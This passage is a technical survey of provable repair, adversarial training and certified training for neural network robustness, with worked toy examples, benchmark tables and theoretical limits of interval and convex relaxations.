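Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the pieces on which a network is linear, but only for regions of one or two dimensions. They therefore repaired an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, only on ten flat slices of its input space. The repair took 21 seconds. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations outside those slices and broke none of the 5,466 correct answers they checked.

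Tao and colleagues removed this limit and the need for a second copy of the network. They add constraints that keep every ReLU in one state throughout a region. The network is then linear there, so meeting the property at the region's corners guarantees it throughout the region. To keep the program linear, each step changes the weights of only one layer, but can also change the constants of that layer and later ones. The constraints are stricter than the property requires, so the method can fail even though a repair exists.

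The same ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so this method can cover its entire valid input space. Tao and colleagues divided that space into 27,600 small pieces and repaired the network on all of them together in 102 seconds. The repaired network provably satisfies all five safety properties that apply to it.

Large networks can also be repaired on single images. Tao and colleagues repaired ResNet152, which has 60 million parameters, on 50 misclassified photographs, and VGG19, which has 144 million, on 50. Each repair took about an hour or less, and the drawdown was at most 1.33 percentage points. Repairs on foggy photographs also raised accuracy on the same photographs with lighter or heavier fog, by 19 points for ResNet152 and 23 for VGG19. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, offers the same kind of guarantee for vision transformers on a chosen set of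 images.

### Local patches

A repair can also avoid drawdown by keeping the old weights and adding a correction that acts only near the failure. In the toy network, a patch could add 0.2 to m inside the square of radius 0.3 and nothing outside it. The worst margin in the square becomes 0.1, and the network's answers at (0.31, 0) and (−1, 1.55) stay the same. Earlier proofs for balls that do not touch the square also stay valid.

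*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) introduced REASSURE, a method that builds a small patch network for the linear piece around each faulty input. It guarantees that the fault is gone, and the change stays local. Tao and colleagues compared it with other methods on the 100 foggy digits, using an MNIST network with 100 neurons in each hidden layer:

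| Method | Drawdown (points) | Generalisation (points) | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 1.28 | 31.53 | 5 seconds |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | 2.13 | 23.34 | 187 seconds |
| REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 490 seconds |
| Lookup table | 0 | 0 | under 1 second |

REASSURE did no better than the lookup table, because a purely local change cannot help inputs elsewhere. Patches can also make a network very large. When Tao and colleagues used REASSURE to repair 500 linear pieces of a deeper MNIST network, the number of parameters grew from 150,000 to 318 million, and classifying one image took a minute.

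Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, build one patch for each norm ball instead of one for each linear piece. Let Pᵢ be the patch for the ball around image xᵢ. The repaired network computes

F(x) = N(x) + the sum of Pᵢ(x) over all balls that contain x.

The method trains each patch using linear bounds like those a verifier computes. For every wrong class, the bounds give an upper limit on how far its score can exceed the correct class's score anywhere in the ball. The training loss is the sum of the positive limits. Once the loss reaches zero, the patched network is provably robust throughout the ball. If training stalls, it cuts the ball into smaller boxes, which tightens the bounds.

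Because this method needs no list of corners, it can repair full balls around images. Chi and colleagues report provable repairs in 100% of cases on several high-dimensional datasets. For an image outside all the balls, a rule of thumb selects which patches to apply. These patches may help the network resist attacks on that image, but no proof guarantees it, and the correction is no longer strictly local.

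### Repairing the early layers

Most provable methods change the last few layers, where the effects on the output are easiest to calculate. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* that this causes much of the drawdown. The early layers turn an image into a list of features, and the later layers assign each set of features to a class. If a repair moves the borders between these classes, it affects every image whose features lie near them. In one of their tests, a network lost nearly 40% of its accuracy when repaired with the method of Tao and colleagues.

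Their tool, ProRepair, changes the early layers instead. It first finds a small box of features that the later layers classify correctly, then adjusts the early layers to move the faulty input's features towards that box. A verifier checks the result. If the proof fails, the tool splits the input region and continues with the parts. Accuracy fell by 1.5% in the same test. ProRepair also repaired all 36 cases in a set of safety violations, compared with eight for the best earlier method, and handled regions with 18 times as many dimensions.

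*WARP* (2026) repairs an inner layer of transformers that process language, then derives a Lipschitz certificate from the margin after the repair. The certified radius applies to the network's internal representation of a text, so it does not directly show which changes of wording are safe.

### Why many balls are harder than one

Each additional ball puts further conditions on the same weights, and these can conflict even when the balls are far apart. Suppose the toy network must also keep the other class within 0.01 of (−1, 1.55), as the original network does. In this second ball, the sum of the ReLUs can be as low as 0.53, so m stays negative only if w is above 0.94. The first ball requires w to be at most 5/6, so no value of w satisfies both. A large network has more weights to adjust, but its conditions can conflict too. With up to 400 photographs, Sotoudeh and Thakur could repair SqueezeNet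 in any of ten layers. With all 752, they proved that two of the layers allowed no repair, and the attempt on a third timed out.

The side effects can also grow with the number of inputs repaired. Tao and colleagues repaired an MNIST network to classify foggy digits correctly. The network used GELU, a smooth activation function common in language models. The drawdown, or loss of accuracy on other inputs, was 0.05 percentage points after repairing one digit, 13 after ten and 42 after 100. *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs* (2025) describes provable repair as infeasible for more than a few hundred inputs.

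High dimension is a separate obstacle for methods that work with corners. An ℓ∞ ball in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, so a full ball around an MNIST digit has 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. Tao and colleagues let only some pixels vary, by up to 0.1. When 16 pixels varied, the ball had 65,536 corners and the repair took more than three and a half hours. Ma and colleagues report that a repair of this size also needs 200 GB of memory. Chi and colleagues avoid the corners by using linear bounds, but their method needs a separate patch for each ball.

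### Repair compared with robust training

Most of the generalisation figures above show how many more foggy digits or photographs a network classifies correctly after repair, not whether small perturbations could still change those answers. Even on that easier measure, the best repair in the table left about half of the foggy digits misclassified.

Some repair methods that offer no proofs aim for robustness on unseen inputs. *DeepProv* (2025) adjusts selected neurons after comparing how a network processes ordinary and attacked inputs. On an MNIST network, changing one layer raised accuracy under the PGD attack from 3.5% to 65.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 97.7% to 97.6%. This result is empirical, however, and repairing a different layer raised accuracy under PGD to just 4.4%.

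Chi and colleagues report that their patches generalise better than adversarial training. But their task is to repair a network from a small number of adversarial examples, whereas robust training normally uses the whole training set. Their proofs cover only the repaired balls. The CIFAR-10 network that Mao and colleagues trained to make proofs easier had a certified accuracy of 35.41% on test images at ε = 8/255, and none of the repairs described here has a comparable certified accuracy on unseen images. Repair is a reasonable place to start when a developer has a few known failures to fix or the network is a controller with five inputs, but an image classifier that must withstand perturbations of new pictures needs to be trained for robustness.

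## Can a network be trained to pass the check?

Training can make a network provably robust on many images if it lowers an upper bound on the loss that any allowed perturbation could cause. On CIFAR-10, the best networks trained this way have a certified accuracy of about 65% at ε = 2/255. At 8/255, the figure is about 36% for ordinary ReLU networks and 40% for one special design. Networks trained on attacked images resist attacks much better, with an empirical robust accuracy of up to 75% at 8/255, but verifiers can prove robustness for hardly any of these networks' predictions.

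### The min–max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L over the training images. The loss is small when the correct class scores well above the others and large when it does not. Robust training replaces the loss at each image x with the highest loss anywhere in the ball around it:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

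Kaulen and colleagues trace this min–max objective to 2018 work by Madry and colleagues. The inner maximum is as hard to compute as the worst margin in the ball, and training would need it for every image at every step. The training program therefore uses an estimate, which can be too low or too high.

The toy network from the earlier sections has the margin m = 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With two classes, the standard loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). In the ball of radius 0.3 around (0, 0), the different estimates are:

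| Where the margin comes from | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The input (0, 0) itself | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| An attack that gets stuck | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| The true minimum in the ball | −0.1 | 0.74 |
| The IBP lower bound | −0.7 | 1.10 |

Adversarial training uses the loss at a point that an attack finds in the ball, so this loss cannot exceed the maximum over the ball. Certified training computes the loss from a guaranteed lower bound on the margin, so the result cannot be below that maximum.

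### Training on attacked images

The usual attack during training is PGD, which repeats the step

x′ ← Π( x′ + η · sign(∇L(f_θ(x′), y)) ).

The gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes with each pixel, and its sign determines whether the pixel moves up or down by η. The projection Π returns the image to the ball and to the valid brightness range. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses ten steps of 2/255 in a ball of radius 8/255. The training program then changes the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images and uses the new weights to attack the next batch.

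PGD can easily get stuck. In the toy network, both ReLUs are off wherever x₁ is below −|x₂|, which covers a quarter of the square. The gradient is zero there, so an attack that starts in this region never moves and returns a margin of 0.5, although the true minimum is −0.1. An attack that starts anywhere else in the square reaches the minimum. Several random starts would almost certainly find the minimum here, but they may not be enough in a large network.

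Many recent networks use a variant called TRADES, whose training loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image. The second, multiplied by a number β, measures how much an attack can change the network's predicted probabilities. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied β on CIFAR-10. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%.

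### The best scores against attacks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by robust accuracy, which is their accuracy under AutoAttack unless another attack has produced a lower figure. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ordinary network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust. The top network on the list, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024), has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust. Wu and colleagues' largest network, which is not on the list, has 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust.

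These results are unusually good. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 98 networks from this leaderboard and found an average clean accuracy of 87.49% and an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.59 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

Much of the recent progress comes from more training data. Huang and colleagues describe robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls during training even though the training loss keeps improving. Adding images generated by a diffusion model reduces this problem. When Wu and colleagues trained a network only on the original CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9%. With a mix of 90% generated and 10% original images, it rose to 73.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. The leaderboard's top network used 300 million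 generated images.

Huang and colleagues also use the diffusion model in the training loss, adding a term that pushes the classifier's internal features for an attacked image toward the diffusion model's features for the same image. They report better clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with no extra computation after training.

More data and larger networks may not close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. In their small study, people also reached about 90% on attacked images, because roughly one image in ten no longer matched its original label. If that estimate of mismatched images is right, the assumption that the true class stays constant within 8/255 is false for some photographs.

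Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024) reports that the leaderboard's top network had an accuracy of 76.36% under a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 73.71% under AutoAttack. The paper adds an operation to this network that removes small variations in its internal values. This raised AutoAttack accuracy to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the operation reduced accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%. Bunzel still lists the uncorrected 75.28% as the best robust accuracy.

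### Why these networks are hard to verify

An adversarially trained network can withstand strong attacks even when a verifier can prove almost none of its predictions robust. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a seven-layer convolutional network on attacked CIFAR-10 images. With perturbations of up to 2/255, its accuracy was 88.23% on clean images and 73.26% under AutoAttack. A branch-and-bound verifier with up to ten minutes per image proved robustness for only six of the first 500 test images. At 8/255, a network trained in the same way had an AutoAttack accuracy of 41.62%, and the verifier proved robustness for none of the images.

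Two small networks show how this can happen:

m = 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

m = 0.5 − ReLU(2x₁)

In a ball of radius ε around (0, 0), both networks have a lowest margin of 0.5 − 2ε. A successful attack therefore gives both the same loss, so adversarial training does not favor either one. But IBP gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 4ε for the first network and the exact minimum for the second. At ε = 0.2, IBP can prove only the second network robust.

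A verifier could resolve the first network with two splits. But in a deep network, loose limits leave many ReLUs unstable, and branch and bound runs out of time. Adversarial training does nothing to prevent this.

### Putting the bound into the loss

Certified training uses the verifier's bounds as part of the loss. For each wrong class i, let zᵢ be a guaranteed lower bound on the correct class's lead over class i, valid throughout the ball. The verified loss is

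L_ver = ln(1 + the sum over i ≠ y of e^(−zᵢ)).

The loss rises as any of these leads shrinks, so no input in the ball can have a higher loss than L_ver. The bound calculation consists of operations with known gradients, so the training program can work out how each weight affects the bound and change the weights to improve it.

The gain in robustness comes from these weight changes. A separate verifier, often with tighter bounds, still has to measure the finished network's robustness on test images.

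If the toy network's two ReLUs share a weight w, as in the section on repair, the IBP bound at ε = 0.3 is 0.5 − 1.2w, which is −0.7 for w = 1. Certified training lowers w, and the bound turns positive once w is below 5/12 (about 0.42). The network is already robust at any w below 5/6, so the loose bound makes training lower w further than robustness requires. This is one reason for the lower clean accuracy that the next section examines.

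Two early methods used tighter bounds. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained a network with one hidden layer using a bound from semidefinite programming. They proved that no perturbation of up to 0.1 could raise its error on MNIST above 35%. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used a linear relaxation that also worked for deeper networks, and proved that the error stayed below 5.8% under perturbations of the same size.

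Both methods required far more computation than ordinary training, which limited the size of the networks. Gowal and colleagues replaced the tight bounds with the much faster IBP in 2018. Their loss combines the ordinary and the verified loss:

κ · L(f_θ(x), y) + (1 − κ) · L_ver.

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls during training, so the network first learns to classify images and then to do so provably.

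CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method by Huan Zhang and colleagues, lies between these approaches. It uses IBP for the hidden layers and the tighter backward linear bounds for the output. RobustBench lists one CROWN-IBP network with a clean accuracy of 44.73% on CIFAR-10. For perturbations of up to 8/255, the network's certified accuracy is 32.24% and its AutoAttack accuracy is 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures, so it is known to within 0.4 points, but the network ranks 92nd on a list ordered by resistance to attack.

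### Raising ε step by step

Certified training usually fails if it starts at the full radius. For each neuron, IBP multiplies the width of each input interval by the absolute value of its weight and adds the results. Suppose each neuron has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, a typical size at the start of training. If we ignore the ReLUs, one layer can then make the intervals ten times as wide, and seven layers can make them ten million times as wide. The resulting loss is very large, and the quickest way to lower it is to shrink the weights until the network can no longer tell images apart.

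The intervals have no width at ε = 0, so the verified loss equals the ordinary loss. Training can start there and increase ε gradually so the weights can adapt. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma makes 160 passes through the training images. The first is ordinary training, the next 80 raise ε from 0 to its final value, and the rest keep it there.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, the method of Gowal and colleagues needed hundreds of passes for this increase. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened it by choosing starting weights that keep the intervals from growing from layer to layer and adding a penalty that keeps the early stages stable. Most later methods use both.

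### Why loose bounds train better than tight ones

Training with IBP often gives higher certified accuracy than training with tighter relaxations, even though a tighter bound is closer to the true worst-case loss. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2022) explains this by two other properties of a relaxation, continuity and sensitivity. A bound may jump when a weight changes slightly, or depend on the weights in such a complicated way that following its gradient gives poor results.

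A single ReLU can produce such a jump. Let its input z range from b − 1 to b + 1, where b is a constant that training can change. For b between −1 and 1, the true minimum of ReLU(z) is 0, and IBP finds it exactly. A linear method bounds the ReLU from below by a line αz, and a common rule picks the slope that leaves the smaller gap overall, which is α = 0 if b is negative and α = 1 if b is positive. The lower bound is therefore 0 when b is just below zero and about −1 when b is just above it. This tiny change in b makes the loss jump, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump.

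Mao and colleagues found that training with IBP produces networks for which its bounds are fairly tight, while other training methods do not (cited in Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*). IBP's bounds are also fairly tight for the second of the two small networks above. A bound that is loose for most networks can still be a good training target, because training can move towards the networks for which it is tight.

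The paradox has exceptions. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned both methods carefully, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 60.94% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 55.99% for IBP. At 8/255, IBP reached 35.35% and CROWN-IBP 34.41%, and CROWN-IBP did well only if it had switched almost completely to IBP bounds by the end of training. De Palma also cites recent attempts to make tighter relaxations easier to train with, so the difficulty may lie in the optimisation rather than in tightness itself.

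### Mixing both losses

Since an attack gives a loss that is too low and IBP one that is too high, newer methods combine them. The simplest is MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024:

L = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_ver,

where L_adv is the loss at the attacked image. For the toy network with α = 0.1, a successful attack gives a combined loss of 0.78, close to the true 0.74. If the attack gets stuck, the combined loss is only 0.54. The mixture is therefore no longer a guaranteed upper bound, and a low value proves nothing.

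SABR, by Müller and colleagues (2023), applies IBP to a small box near the attacked image instead of the whole ball. The box has radius τε, with τ between 0 and 1, and the method moves its centre inwards if needed to keep the box within the ball. In the toy network with ε = 0.3 and τ = 1/3, if the attack finds (0.3, 0), the box has radius 0.1 and centre (0.2, 0). Both ReLUs output at most 0.4 there, so IBP gives a margin of −0.3, which is between the true margin of −0.1 and the −0.7 that IBP gives for the whole ball. SABR can overestimate the worst-case margin if the worst input lies outside the small box.

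De Palma calls such losses expressive if a single setting, α, can move them smoothly from the attack loss to the IBP loss. The best setting often gives IBP little weight. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma used α = 0.01 with a closely related loss. Melis and colleagues varied α from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network classified more images correctly, but then dropped sharply as proofs became too hard.

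Networks trained on a mixture need a stronger verifier than those trained on IBP alone, because they don't have to be simple enough for IBP to prove everything. In the results that Kaulen and colleagues collected, one MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 51.35% with quick linear bounds and 63.24% with branch and bound. The weights were the same, so the difference of almost 12 points comes from the verifier.

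### Learning from a robust teacher

Two papers from 2026 use distillation to train a certifiable network, with an adversarially trained network as the teacher. The student network is trained to imitate the teacher's outputs or internal features as well as to give the right answers. In both papers the teacher and student have the same architecture, so the aim is to pass on the teacher's accuracy, not to make the network smaller.

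Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, changes the attack part of the mixed loss:

L = (1 − α) · KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α · L_ver.

P stands for the predicted class probabilities, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The student should give the attacked image x_adv the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image x. Melis and colleagues prove that, for a given attacked image, training the student this way changes the weights in the same way as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels.

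With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling however large the correct class's lead becomes. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher assigns 90% to one class and 10% to another, the loss is lowest when the student's two scores differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother, but they do not test this explanation separately.

The student has to be trained on attacked images to withstand attacks. In an experiment at 8/255 without the IBP term, a student trained to match the teacher only on clean images had a clean accuracy of 81.32% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 0.52%. When it was trained to match the teacher on attacked images, its AutoAttack accuracy was 41.64%, close to the teacher's 42.48%.

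De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty for the distance between the student's and teacher's values just before the last layer, rather than between their final probabilities. The penalty takes into account both the attacked image and the IBP limits for the whole ball. Over six training runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one point, and the change in certified accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

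Results varied much less between De Palma's repeated runs than between Le and Cao's random seeds. De Palma's main comparisons used four or six runs per method, and the 95% confidence intervals for certified accuracy extend at most 0.85 points either side of the average. This implies a standard deviation between runs of less than one point, compared with up to 28.9 points for Le and Cao's ordinary MNIST networks. The datasets and radii differ, but the comparison suggests that certified training makes robustness much more repeatable.

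The student is much less accurate than the teacher on clean images. At 8/255, De Palma's teacher had a clean accuracy of 78.16%, and one of the students had 55.13%. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell less, from 41.62% to 36.80%. Certified accuracy, measured on the first 500 test images, rose from 0% to 35.8%.

### Tuning every method equally

Published comparisons of these methods can mislead because each method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. If one paper reports a network with 80% clean and 63% certified accuracy and another reports 77% and 64%, neither network is better on both measures. Researchers may also have tuned the older method less carefully.

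Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared methods by their Pareto fronts. A trained network belongs to the Pareto front if no other network is at least as good on both measures and better on one. They studied IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, all with the field's standard seven-layer architecture. For each method, an automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, how long ε increases during training, and the loss weights. The search used quick bounds to estimate certified accuracy. α,β-CROWN then checked the best networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

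The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, both in percent. The first four rows come from Kaulen and colleagues, who list two networks for each method and benchmark; the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. The CC-Dist figures are De Palma's averages. The last two rows come from Melis and colleagues and include results for SortNet, a network with a built-in limit on its sensitivity to ℓ∞ perturbations.

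| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
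| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

At 8/255, the six methods for ReLU networks differ by less than 1.5 points in certified accuracy. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so their ranking means little. Only SortNet does clearly better, but it does much worse at the smaller radii.

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that advances at this radius have been much smaller than earlier papers suggested. In the original publications, MTL-IBP led an improved version of IBP from 2021 by 4.4 points in clean accuracy and 0.5 points in certified accuracy. After equal tuning, a comparable pair of networks differs by only 1.6 and 0.2 points. All four methods contribute networks to the combined Pareto front, where IBP and CROWN-IBP are the best choices for higher clean accuracy.

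At the smaller radii, the newer methods are clearly better, and earlier papers had understated their accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the original SABR paper reported 28.85% clean and 20.46% certified accuracy, while the tuned version reached 40.61% and 28.86%. SABR tends to give the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. Tuning also helped the older methods, raising CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy at 2/255 by more than five points over the original result and its certified accuracy by almost six. Part of the improvement came from keeping the gradual shift from the ordinary to the verified loss, which later researchers had dropped as unnecessary.

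These results also make the claims for distillation look weaker. Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT as the best method on TinyImageNet, with a certified accuracy of 28.19%, but they compare it with an earlier MTL-IBP result of 27.73%. The tuned version of MTL-IBP reaches 30.67% without a teacher. When they tested CC-Dist at 2/255, it reached a certified accuracy of 59.80%, more than four points below De Palma's average. Much of their reported 5.4-point lead over CC-Dist is therefore probably due to the choice of teacher and settings, and they acknowledge that further tuning could narrow the gap. Nobody has yet tuned the two distillation methods with the same search used for the other four.

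All the scores in the table are probably somewhat higher than the networks would get on new images. Researchers in this field usually tune their settings on the same images they use for the final score, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they repeated the search for CIFAR-10 with a separate set of images for tuning, the Pareto fronts were worse in nearly every case. They took these images from the training set, so part of the drop may come from having less training data.

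Checking the trained networks takes a long time, but much of that time is unnecessary for comparing methods. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verification took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds produced the same Pareto front in 208 hours. Kaulen and colleagues recommend aiming for networks that are quick to verify instead of raising certified accuracy through longer checks.

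## Why does provable robustness cost accuracy?

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the certified networks of the previous section classify only 51% to 55% of unperturbed images correctly. One of De Palma's networks, trained on attacked images, reaches 78%, and ordinary networks reach about 95%. The proof method could cause part of this loss, because it accepts only some of the networks that are in fact robust. Robustness might also conflict with accuracy however a network is trained, or the networks might be too small, trained on too little data or poorly optimised. At this radius, the need for a proof appears to be the largest cause. An unavoidable conflict explains little, since the best networks trained on attacked images are about as accurate on clean images as ordinary ones.

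### What a loose bound costs

The toy network with a shared weight w has the margin

m = 0.5 − w(ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)).

It is robust within 0.3 of (0, 0) for every w below 0.833, but an IBP proof needs w below 0.417.

Lowering w also moves the boundary between the classes. For positive x₁ and x₂ = 0, the margin is 0.5 − 2wx₁, so the boundary is at x₁ = 0.25/w. Suppose the input (0.6, 0) belongs to the other class. The network classifies it correctly when w = 0.8, with a margin of −0.46, but misclassifies it when w = 0.4, with a margin of 0.02.

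| Proof method at ε = 0.3 | w must be below | Boundary lies beyond x₁ = |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | 0.833 | 0.30 |
| Linear bounds | 0.556 | 0.45 |
| IBP | 0.417 | 0.60 |

Every value of w that allows an IBP proof makes the network misclassify (0.6, 0). Linear bounds allow a proof at w = 0.5, where the network still classifies that input correctly. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on both the proof method and the form of this network. A developer who could add and rearrange neurons might find a network with the right boundary and tight interval bounds.

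### What interval bounds can express

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves a limit on what interval bound propagation (IBP) can verify, using three points on a line. The point 0 belongs to one class, and −2 and 2 belong to the other. A classifier such as the sign of 1 − |x| is robust at all three points for every radius below 1. But no ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, lets IBP prove this for every radius below 1.

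The proof starts from the fact that such a network's score must be zero at −1 and 1, where the class changes. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network has the same output at two points, IBP's range for some interval strictly between them includes that output. IBP therefore cannot rule out a score of zero on some interval strictly between −1 and 1, although the true score there is positive.

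This still leaves room for a proof at any single radius below 1. Take the network

f(x) = 1 − k·ReLU(x − 1 + 1/k) − k·ReLU(−x − 1 + 1/k),

where k is at least 1. Its class boundaries are at −1 and 1 for every k. IBP proves robustness at all three points for radii below 1 − 1/(2k), which is 0.5 for k = 1, 0.95 for k = 10 and 0.995 for k = 100. The provable radius never reaches 1, but it comes as close as the developer likes if the score is allowed to change more steeply near the boundary.

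Mirman and colleagues' theorem explains less of the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy than they claim, because it concerns radii right up to half the distance between classes, and the radii commonly used for photographs are much smaller. They also proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. If points at 2, 4, 6 and so on alternate between two classes, and the network must score exactly 1 or −1 at each point, IBP cannot prove robustness at radius α once there are 2/α + 5 points (rounded up). At α = 0.5, IBP fails with nine points, even though some network with one hidden layer is robust at all of them. This result does not apply to the deeper networks generally used in certified training.

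Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved a more positive result for deeper networks in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ, some ReLU network has IBP bounds within δ of the function's true range on every box. So if a robust classifier has a clear margin around each image, IBP can certify some network that gives the same answers there. They conclude that when training fails to find this network, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser failed.

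However, the network in the proof may be too large to build. The construction divides the input space into a grid, which would have about 10⁹²⁵ cells for a CIFAR-10 image even with only two cells per input number. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most common activation functions and showed that no efficient construction works for every function, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. Such a construction would also provide a quick way to estimate any network's output range, a problem the paper proves is harder than the NP-complete ones. These results concern the worst case, and classifying photographs may be easier, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

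### What tighter relaxations can express

Tighter relaxations also have limits. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied which continuous piecewise-linear functions have a ReLU network whose bounds are exact on every box. With one input, IBP can be exact for functions that only rise or only fall, but not for every V-shaped function. The triangle relaxation can also be exact for V-shaped functions, and a relaxation that treats several neurons together can be exact for every continuous piecewise-linear function of one input.

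With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation gives inexact bounds for a function as simple as the larger of x₁ and x₂. A network can compute this function as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs range from 0 to 1, the ReLU's upper line is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5, so the upper bound on the output is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5. This bound reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), but the function's true maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box.

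A robustness proof needs only a positive lower bound on the margin in the balls around particular images. That bound can be loose, so the proof does not require exact bounds on every box. The theorem rules out exact bounds for some simple functions, but it does not rule out an accurate classifier with a proof at nearly every test image.

Tighter relaxations may still help training because they let more networks pass the check. A convex function of one input with n straight pieces, such as a V shape, can be built from n − 1 ReLUs. Each ReLU can face left or right, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible networks. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them, while a linear method that always uses the same lower line is exact for at most one. Baader, Müller and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations could produce more accurate networks if researchers solved the optimisation problems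 that now make it perform worse than IBP.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that relaxations that treat all the neurons of a layer together can also fail, because they are still convex. In their example, the first layer's outputs (u₁, u₂) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never the halfway point (1, 1). The second layer computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every output the first layer can produce but 0 at (1, 1). Any convex relaxation of the first layer includes (1, 1), so the lower bound is 0 instead of 1.

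Mao, Zhang and Vechev proved that a relaxation's error can be arbitrarily large, even if the relaxation spans several layers, unless it covers the whole network at once. They also proved that every continuous function made of straight pieces can be expressed by a network that the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Methods that treat each neuron separately cannot do this for every such function. The construction adds a final step that clips the output to its exact limits, so a developer would need to know those limits before building the network. They checked all their proofs in the proof assistant Lean. They suggest that certified training with such relaxations may work better than current methods, but leave practical algorithms to future work.

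### The measured cost of a proof

None of these theorems gives the accuracy loss in percentage points, so comparisons between trained networks are more informative. In the comparison by Mao, Balauca and Vechev at 8/255, the certifiable network was 24 points less accurate on clean images than a network of the same design that resisted attacks equally well, so robustness alone cannot explain the difference.

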